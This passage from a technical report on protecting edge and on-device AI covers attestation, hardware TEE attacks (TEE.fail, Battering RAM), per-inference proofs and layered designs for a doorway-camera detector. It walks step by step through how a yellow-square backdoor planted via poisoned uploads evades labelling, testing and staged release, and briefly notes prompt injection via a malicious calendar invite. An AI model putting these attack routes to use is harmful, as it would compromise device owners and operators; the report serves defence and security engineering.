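Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, found a weakness that ArrowCloak shares with several other published schemes. They propose a stronger disguise, but tested it only against their existing attack and do not claim universal security. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes another attack, which recovers all of a model's weights when the TEE reuses random numbers to save time.

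Many of these attacks need the public model that the victim's model was built from. The example manufacturer is exposed to them because it downloads a general image model and retrains it on images of doorways. It would do better to protect a small model completely, or to train private additions to a public model, as TEESlice does. Disguising weights makes little sense on the camera, which has no fast processor outside the protected environment to compute with them.

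### Remote attestation, step by step

A TEE is of little use to a manufacturer that cannot tell whether a distant gateway really has one. Suppose the gateway stores its model in encrypted form and has to request the key from a server:

1. **Challenge.** The server sends a fresh random number, so that an intruder cannot replay an old answer.
2. **Measurement.** A trusted component on the gateway calculates hashes of the software.
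3. **Signature.** The component signs the hashes, the random number and a newly created public key. It uses a signing key that the hardware keeps from ordinary software.
4. **Comparison.** The server checks the signature and the random number, then compares the hashes with a list of approved values.
5. **Release.** If everything matches, the server encrypts the model key with the new public key and sends it. The server could instead allow the gateway onto a network.

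The new public key in step 3 protects against a hacked gateway that forwards the challenge to a clean gateway of the same type and returns the clean one's answer. The hacked gateway cannot use the server's reply, because only the clean one holds the matching private key.

The measurement usually covers several programs, which start one after another. The hardware can combine them in a single register, R:

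new R = hash(old R, hash of the next program)

Each program measures the next one and adds the measurement to a register before starting it. Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a chosen value, so a malicious program cannot erase the record of its own start.

The approved list needs regular maintenance. A fleet with three hardware versions, two current firmware releases and two current models has 12 valid combinations. If the manufacturer releases an update before adding its hashes to the list, the updated gateways cannot get their keys. If it leaves old hashes on the list, a gateway with a known flaw still passes. Sen and Dasgupta also mention the extra network traffic and the need for reliable key management.

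### Releasing keys in customer-owned buildings

Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (September 2026) applies this method to models on customers' premises. The article recommends a design but reports no measurements, and Microsoft sells attestation and key-management services.

The article distinguishes attestation, which shows whether the gateway's software and hardware are acceptable, from provenance records, which show where the model and other components came from. Microsoft recommends releasing keys and data only if both checks succeed, because either the gateway or the model can be compromised while the other is sound. The system that built the model should supply the same kind of evidence about itself.

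Microsoft also recommends treating each release as a lease that the gateway must renew with fresh evidence. With a 24-hour lease, a gateway hacked just after a check could keep receiving new data and credentials for almost a day. A one-hour lease shortens that time but stops the gateway during any internet outage longer than an hour, so sites without a reliable connection need a local way to check evidence. Ending a lease does not recover weights that an intruder has already copied.

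If the TEE covers only the main processor, the weights become readable when they move to an unprotected accelerator such as a graphics processor. Microsoft says an operation should wait unless the hardware can both protect the data and supply acceptable evidence. Following this advice would mean not running the protected model at all on many existing gateways.

### What attestation leaves open

A correct measurement shows that a device loaded the expected software, but not that the detector is accurate, that its training data had not been poisoned, or that the camera is pointed at a real doorway. If someone taped a photograph of an empty hall in front of the lens, the hashes would stay the same.

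Software can also change after the measurement. If an attacker exploits a memory error in the gateway's language model program an hour after it starts, the register still holds the hash of the original program, so repeating the attestation may not reveal the intrusion. Regular restarts remove malware that exists only in memory, but the attacker can exploit the same flaw again.

A TEE also does not control what a model does with its legitimate permissions. An assistant that reads a malicious calendar invitation can open a window even if its environment has passed attestation. Microsoft recommends using a separate program with fixed rules to decide which of the model's requested actions to carry out.

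### Attacks on data-centre processors

All of this depends on the secrecy of the hardware's signing key. In 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail and Battering RAM, two attacks on server processors. Both use an interposer, a small circuit board that the attacker inserts between a memory module and its slot. According to the researchers, the parts cost less than $1,000 for TEE.fail and about $50 for Battering RAM.

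Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, traces both attacks to how these processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. If a program writes the bits of a secret key one by one to the same address, and nothing else in that block of memory changes, an attacker watching the memory sees only two encrypted values, one for 0 and one for 1. The attacker can then recover the key from the order of these values by trying both ways of matching them to 0 and 1.

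TEE.fail watches memory traffic in this way. Battering RAM makes two addresses point to the same memory location, so the attacker can reach protected data through the wrong one. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that TEE.fail can extract the key that certifies attestations on Intel TDX. With that key, an attacker can sign whatever measurements the server expects, receive the model key and run the model without protection.

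Intel and AMD say that physical attacks of this kind are outside the threat models of these products. That is defensible for a guarded data centre, where an intruder would have to open a server unnoticed, but it is a serious gap for servers on customers' premises, because the customer may be the person the manufacturer wants to hide the model from. Intel's older SGX processors for consumers varied the encryption with every write and resisted this kind of attack, but Intel discontinued the technology partly because of its effect on performance. Sakurai therefore does not expect a robust hardware fix soon.

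*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors that uses only software and needs no physical access. The attacker runs code on the chip's built-in security processor, then reads out the secret seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys. AMD's chips use a different key for each firmware version, but anyone with the seed can calculate all of them and make an outdated server look fully updated.

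### Proving where a server stands

Until better hardware is available, a server can check for evidence that a machine is in a guarded building. In Sakurai's design, the data centre's operator reads each processor's unique identifier and signs a certificate for it. During attestation, the verifier checks that the identifier in the evidence matches one of these certificates. An attacker who has extracted a key from a processor at home fails this check, because the chipmaker's certificate ties the key to that processor, which the operator has not certified.

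The extra check took about 5 milliseconds, adding 36% to the time for a local TDX verification and 4.5% to the time for an SGX verification that used a remote service. The check is much faster than the approach in *Proof of Cloud* (2025), which also relies on a separate security chip or a software version of one. Sakurai cites 300 to 550 milliseconds for that step.

Intel has proposed a similar certificate of ownership for its own processors, and AMD issues special keys to registered cloud providers. All these methods depend on the organisation's physical security and purchasing, so they do not protect an unguarded device such as a gateway in a hallway cupboard. They also do not stop an employee with access to the servers, and an attacker might extract a key before the organisation takes delivery of a machine.

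### Proving a single inference

Ordinary attestation shows which detector a camera has installed, but a hacked camera could still report "no person" without running it. A proof of execution connects a particular answer to a particular run of the program. In *VECODI*, Kiri and colleagues demonstrate this on a NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q, a microcontroller board with TrustZone-M:

1. The verifier sends a random number and names the function to run.
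2. The Secure World closes the memory that holds the detector and its code to all other software.
3. The detector reads the image sensor directly and analyses the picture.
4. If it finishes without interference, the Secure World signs the result together with the random number and measurements of the code and model.
5. The verifier checks the signature and accepts the answer. It never needs to see the picture.

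The detector runs in a third environment, which is more protected than the Normal World but has no control over the Secure World. A bug in the inference software can therefore corrupt a result or expose the model, but it does not give an attacker the device's other secrets. This arrangement has 95.64% less trusted code than earlier designs that put inference in the Secure World.

The protection added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, to an inference, which implies that the inference itself took about 1.2 seconds. If the added time stayed the same, the overhead for a detector that took 100 milliseconds would be about 0.8%.

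Hardware attestation of every answer can take far longer on other systems. *Laminator* (2024) found that it added between 39% and 3,955% to inference time, because producing the attestation signature took longer than running many of the models. Signing each answer with an ordinary software key reduced the overhead to between 0.17% and 1.17%. The TEE can protect this key, and a single hardware attestation can authenticate it.

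VECODI also lets the manufacturer limit how many inferences a customer may run, even if the customer controls the rest of the device. This could slow down attempts to copy the model by querying it on a device that needs only a few inferences a day. It helps less with a door camera, which may need thousands a day.

If the camera attached proofs only to alerts, malware could escape detection by suppressing an alert. The gateway would also have to challenge the camera regularly, which would serve the same purpose as the heartbeat messages described earlier. A challenge every minute means 1,440 proofs a day, which take little computing time but require a battery-powered radio to transmit often.

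Kiri and colleagues leave side channels, induced faults and other invasive attacks out of their threat model, so the debug locks and per-device keys described earlier are still necessary. Reading the sensor from protected code stops malware from substituting a stored picture, but if somebody opens the case and replaces the sensor, the camera will sign results based on false pictures.

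## Complete defensive designs and the rules that shape them

Each of the protections described so far covers one part of the route from the camera to the data centre. A complete design must also specify where each protection runs, which machines it relies on and what happens when it fails.

### Four designs that cover every tier

In their survey, Dang and colleagues recommend matching each protection to a machine that can support it. Sen and Dasgupta propose a similar three-tier design. *Zero-Trust Agentic Federated Learning for Secure IIoT Defense Systems* (2025) applies the same idea to intrusion detection for industrial devices. In *Federated Learning and LLM-Driven Threat Intelligence for Zero Trust IoT Architecture*, Alshehri and Tunc (2026) also apply it to intrusion detection.

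| Design | What runs where | What has to be trustworthy | Main attacks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues | filtering and attestation near devices; screening and rate limits at gateways; aggregation and records on servers | depends on the deployment | poisoning, data leaks, model copying, network attacks, fake participants |
| Sen and Dasgupta | key storage and attestation on devices; anomaly detection and federated learning at gateways; models, logs and policies in the cloud | the hardware that holds the keys | tampering, network attacks, model copying, poisoning, adversarial examples |
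| *Zero-Trust Agentic Federated Learning for Secure IIoT Defense Systems* | intrusion detector, its training and attestation on devices; checks and aggregation one level up; coordination in the cloud | a security chip in each device, and the machines that check it | hacked devices, poisoned updates, adversarial traffic |
| Alshehri and Tunc | anomaly detector trained across devices; a language model that chooses responses | device certificates and the language model | unauthorised access, abnormal behaviour |

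The industrial design combines two checks, each of which makes up for weaknesses in the other. Before a device contributes to training, its security chip signs a token containing the device's identity, the time and measurements of its software. This check excludes devices with altered software. Updates also have to pass a robust aggregation rule, because an unaltered device can still send a harmful update, for example if somebody has fed it false data. The example camera could not take part, because it has no security chip and too little memory to train a model.

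Dang and colleagues surveyed other people's work, and Sen and Dasgupta call their architecture conceptual. Alshehri and Tunc tested their system on Raspberry Pis with various sensors and report an F1 score of 0.9091, or 10/11. Five correct detections and one mistake would produce that score, although a larger test could too. They also report a ROC-AUC of 1.0, which means the detector scored every abnormal example higher than every normal one, so a better alarm threshold would have avoided all the mistakes. Perfect separation suggests a small or easy test.

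The devices send messages through MQTT, the same broker-based protocol that Meari's cameras used. Both sides of each connection must present a certificate, which keeps strangers out. Certificates alone would not have prevented the fault at Meari, where the broker let genuine customers read messages from other people's devices. Letting a language model respond to threats autonomously also exposes the system to indirect prompt injection.

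Sen and Dasgupta also describe a working system with a similar structure, the City Brain in Hangzhou, China. Servers near road junctions analyse video from thousands of traffic cameras and send only anonymised summaries to higher levels. The cameras' views overlap, neighbouring servers can take over each other's work, and operators can quickly withdraw a faulty model. Sen and Dasgupta treat reported improvements in congestion and emergency vehicle routing as evidence of "trusted edge intelligence". Better traffic flow shows that dividing the work this way is practical, but not that the system would withstand an attack.

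Adding layers does not always add protection. Secure aggregation, for example, interferes with anomaly detection, so Dang and colleagues want designers to test such combinations. How well even a single layer works can depend heavily on the attack and the participants' data. Their survey cites tests of centred clipping, an aggregation rule that limits how far each update can pull the average, in which a quarter of the participants were malicious. When the attackers kept their updates within the normal spread, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 78.5% if participants had similar data and 59.3% if their data varied. When the attackers reversed their updates, accuracy fell to 10% in both cases, the same as guessing.

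### What a blockchain would add

A blockchain is a list of records, grouped into blocks, that several organisations each keep an identical copy of. Each block contains a hash of the previous one, so anyone who changes an old record also has to change every later block and get the other organisations to accept the result. Sen and Dasgupta discuss using a blockchain to record model updates, attestations and configuration changes. It could also make federated learning less dependent on a single server. *Architecting Trust* (2026) combines a blockchain with trusted execution environments and middleware (software that connects different devices and services).

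The records would have to be stored on gateways or servers. If 10,000 cameras each recorded 20 alerts a day at 200 bytes per record, every copy of the records would grow by 40 MB a day, which is 20 times the example camera's total storage. Recording only weekly model releases would add about 10 KB a year.

A blockchain also depends on who runs it. Common methods of reaching agreement within a fixed group need at least

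n = 3f + 1 members to tolerate f dishonest ones

Four members, such as the manufacturer, the building's owner, an insurer and an auditor, could therefore tolerate one dishonest member. If the manufacturer ran all four copies, an intruder in its data centre might control them all, and the blockchain would offer little more than an ordinary log.

Such a system can stop an insider from secretly deleting the record of a release, but it cannot verify that a record was true when somebody added it. A hacked camera could add a false alert, and a thief with the signing key could register a malicious model. A blockchain also does not keep a model secret.

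Sen and Dasgupta warn that reaching agreement takes time and computation, which may not suit systems that must respond immediately. *Architecting Trust* reports acceptable overhead in a quantitative evaluation, but this result does not show how well the design resists attacks.

A transparency log offers much of the benefit of a blockchain for less work. One organisation runs the log, and outsiders check that it never changes or removes an entry. The log arranges its hashes in a tree, so a proof that a release is among a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and the camera could easily check it. A blockchain makes more sense when several organisations have to write to the same record and none of them will let another run it.

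### A layered design for the camera

The example manufacturer does not need every protection in these designs. Because it trains on uploaded pictures, it has no use for secure aggregation, but it has to guard a large store of readable pictures.

| Place | Protections | What they depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | locked debug port, secure boot, its own key, clips encrypted for the server | the chip's locks and the signed firmware |
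| Local network | TLS, and access only to the gateway | correct rules on the access point |
| Gateway | heartbeat checks, comparison with a door sensor, a local alarm | prompt security updates |
| Training | upload limits, human labelling, provenance records, tests of the 8-bit file | careful staff and contractors |
| Release | two approvers, a separate signing service, staged release | separate logins for the approvers |
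| Cloud service | ownership checks, short-lived tokens, limits on commands | correct access rules |

### A stolen camera

The camera sends the gateway a heartbeat message every minute. If a thief pulls the camera off the wall, the gateway raises an alarm after three missed messages, so residents are alerted within about three minutes. A power cut or a jammed radio would trigger the same alarm, so someone has to go and look.

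The locked debug port stops a thief who has only a cable, but one with laboratory equipment may eventually read the camera's key from the chip. The thief can then send false alerts from nearby until the operator blocks that key, although the network rules allow access only to the gateway. Clips waiting for upload stay unreadable without the server's private key.

Stealing the detector's weights does permanent damage, because the thief can use them to prepare adversarial examples for every other doorway camera in the fleet. The camera also stores a Wi-Fi password. If 20 cameras share it and one is stolen, the operator has to change the password on the other 19, so giving each camera its own network login saves a lot of work.

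A thief might also alter the camera and put it back. Its chip lacks TrustZone-M and cannot provide strong evidence that the camera is unaltered, so the operator should replace any camera that disappears and returns without explanation. This design would raise no alarm if the attacker instead bought an identical camera in a shop.

### A poisoned update

If somebody alters a signed model on its way to the camera, the signature and hash checks reject it. Poisoned training data is harder to deal with. Suppose an attacker who controls ten of the fleet's 10,000 cameras tries the yellow-square backdoor described earlier, using pictures of empty doorways:

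1. **Upload.** The limit on each camera reduces the attacker's share of the training data from 9% to 0.1%. This may prevent the backdoor, but there is no guarantee.
2. **Labelling.** The labellers see nothing wrong, because the doorways really are empty.
3. **Testing.** The model passes, because no test picture contains a person wearing a yellow square.
4. **Signing.** The provenance records are complete, so the service signs the model.
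5. **Staged release.** The first 100 cameras work normally. If the attacker plans to use the backdoor at only one building with one camera, the chance that this camera is in the first group is 1%.

The backdoored model therefore reaches the whole fleet. When the attacker uses the backdoor, the door sensor provides the first good chance of detection. If the sensor records the door opening at three in the morning and the camera reports nobody, the gateway can raise an alarm without relying on the detector.

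Once investigators know the trigger, they can search the training data for yellow squares and use the provenance records to find the cameras that sent those images. The manufacturer can release the previous weights under a new sequence number, remove everything those ten cameras uploaded and retrain the model. But if nobody investigates the mismatch at the door, the backdoor may remain in the model for years.

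### A stolen cloud credential

An attacker steals a token from a support engineer's laptop. The token gives access to one customer's 20 cameras for 15 minutes, and the ownership check blocks requests for other customers' cameras.

Fifteen minutes is enough to copy that customer's archive, because a connection of just over 2 megabits per second can transfer a month of alerts (240 MB by the earlier estimate) in that time. The short lifetime therefore needs to be combined with another limit, such as 50 pictures per support session. Customer-held keys, as in Apple's HomeKit, would protect the whole archive but rule out training on the pictures.

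The token does not allow its holder to sign firmware, and the cameras send live video only to phones the owner has paired with them. If the attacker turns off the alerts, the cameras turn them back on after an hour unless somebody in the building confirms the change. A well-prepared burglar could use that hour, so the gateway should notify residents immediately that the alerts are off.

An attacker with a stolen administrator's credential would do more damage. The command service lets one person send a command to 100 cameras, or 1% of the fleet, before it requires a second person's approval. The manufacturer can find out what happened only if it keeps its logs where the stolen account cannot delete them.

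### A reduced version for a door sensor

The door sensor in this design is much weaker than the camera. If it uses the ATmega328, the 8-bit chip with 2 KB of RAM, it can't run TLS. According to NIST's draft *IoT Product Cybersecurity Guidelines for the Federal Government* (Fagan, Megas and colleagues, 2026), another component, such as a hub, may be able to supply what such a device lacks, or the buyer can add a control such as a separate network. If the remaining risk is too high, the buyer has to accept it or do without the product.

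The sensor can at least authenticate its messages. One byte for the reading, four for a counter and eight for an authentication tag make 13 bytes in total. The gateway takes over most of the other work:

| Protection | Camera | Door sensor | Risk that remains for the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | secure boot | locked memory only | somebody who opens the case can install other firmware |
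| Messages | TLS with certificates | encryption and tags using the sensor's own key | anyone who extracts the key can read messages recorded earlier |
| Updates | signed, over the air | by hand | a flaw remains until somebody visits |
| Monitoring | heartbeats and comparison with the sensor | heartbeats and comparison with the camera | false readings that match the camera's |
| Network access | gateway only | gateway only | a hacked gateway can misuse both |

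Updating 10,000 sensors by hand, at 20 minutes per visit, would take more than 3,300 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. The gateway should therefore give the sensor very little authority. It can sound an alarm in response to a reading, but should never unlock a door on that basis.

### Many defences against theft, few against misleading inputs

A printed pattern that hides a person from the detector would get past every layer of the camera's design except the comparison with the door sensor. The review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues found a similar gap in research on models that run on phones and other devices:

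| Subject | Attack papers | Defence papers |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of models | 4 of 17 (24%) | 27 of 44 (61%) |
| Adversarial attacks | 6 (35%) | 0 |
| Private data | 2 | 10 |
| Tampering | 2 | 3 |
| Physical attacks | 2 | 3 |
| Draining the device's resources | 1 | 0 |

The review's figures are not entirely consistent. The share of defence papers about theft is half in the abstract, around two thirds in the conclusion and 61% according to the counts. The defence counts also add up to 43 instead of 44. There are 71 studies in the text but 61 at the end of the selection table. The ten earlier surveys that the review discusses separately would explain this difference.

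The gap probably looks larger than it is because of the search terms. To find defences, Tsiatsikas and colleagues searched for words such as "trusted execution", "obfuscation" and "differential privacy", but not "adversarial" or "robust". Their search for attacks did include "adversarial", so it could still have found some of the missing defences. But both searches also required a phrase such as "on-device inference" or "TinyML". Adversarial training happens in the data centre, and a paper about it may never mention the device. Costa and Pinto tested six defences on small models, but their work is not among the reviewed papers, so the lack of matching papers does not mean that nobody has studied such defences.

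Protecting a model from theft can also make it harder to fool. In one attack that the review describes, researchers converted models from phone apps back into an editable form. Adversarial attacks that used the recovered models succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 10% without them. But keeping a model secret is not enough, because attackers can train an imitation from its answers. In another experiment, attacks that used this method on ten real apps succeeded 67% of the time on average.

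Only two of the defence papers deal with TinyML, and both are about tampering. One, IoTCloak, uses a microcontroller's hardware watchpoints, normally a debugging tool, to detect attempts to overwrite the model in memory. It uses hashes to check the areas that the watchpoints cannot cover.

### What official guidance requires of the model

Recent documents address products like the camera in different ways. ETSI, a European standards organisation, published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223) in 2025. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical processes, such as those in factories and power stations.

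| | NIST draft | ETSI standard | Multi-agency principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main audience | US federal agencies that buy IoT products | organisations that develop or run AI systems | operators of industrial control systems |
| Focus | the whole product, including its gateway, app and cloud service | the model, its data and the system around it | safe use of AI in a physical process |
| Status | draft, comments closed on 24 August 2026 | adopted on 8 December 2025, national adoption due by 30 September 2026 | published, voluntary |

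The NIST draft offers the least guidance on the model itself. Fagan and colleagues list questions for buyers about the data a product collects, where the data goes, known vulnerabilities and how the manufacturer delivers updates. None covers how often a model is wrong or how it responds to hostile inputs. An agency could still make testing for these a condition of purchase, because the draft lets each organisation decide which requirements a product must meet.

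The NIST revision's focus on the whole product is an improvement over the earlier focus on devices, since the faults at DJI and Meari were in the cloud. The existing guidelines apply until NIST finishes the revision. NIST has also started to revise the companion catalogue of detailed requirements.

ETSI goes much further. Among other things, it requires developers to:

- design systems to withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs
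- publish hashes of the model components they supply to others
- record how they obtained public training data and where it came from
- repeat evaluations of released models that they intend to use
- test the security of every model before release

Other measures are only recommended, such as independent security testers, a full re-evaluation after each major update, and checks on whether a model's answers reveal its design or training data.

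The requirement to withstand adversarial attacks is hard to interpret. ETSI sets no minimum accuracy under attack and no limit on how much an attacker may alter a picture, so two manufacturers could claim to meet the requirement with very different detectors. ETSI also accepts that AI systems will remain risky despite controls. In Costa and Pinto's tests, even an adversarially trained person detector did worse than guessing under one attack. A separate ETSI document covers how to assess conformity.

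Some of the other rules would affect the example camera. ETSI allows private training data only in training and development environments, so the manufacturer could not put training pictures on the camera for the self-test after an update. The manufacturer would have to use other pictures, which would also be safer if somebody stole the camera. Operators must tell users before updating a model, and must log what the system and its users do. The camera has little room for logs, so the gateway would have to keep them.

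Estonia quickly adopted the standard as EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which has been valid since 31 December 2025. EVS lists no directive or regulation linked to it, so a manufacturer should not assume that following the standard also satisfies the Cyber Resilience Act.

The multi-agency principles focus more on how operators use a model than on how developers build it. The agencies want operators to test AI before relying on it, keep people responsible for decisions and ensure the process stays safe if the AI fails. A camera that only sends alerts is outside the principles' main scope. If a factory used the same detector to stop a machine when somebody came too close, the advice would matter a great deal, because the detector gets roughly one picture in seven wrong. The factory would need a separate safety device, such as a light barrier,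 that can stop the machine regardless of the detector's output.
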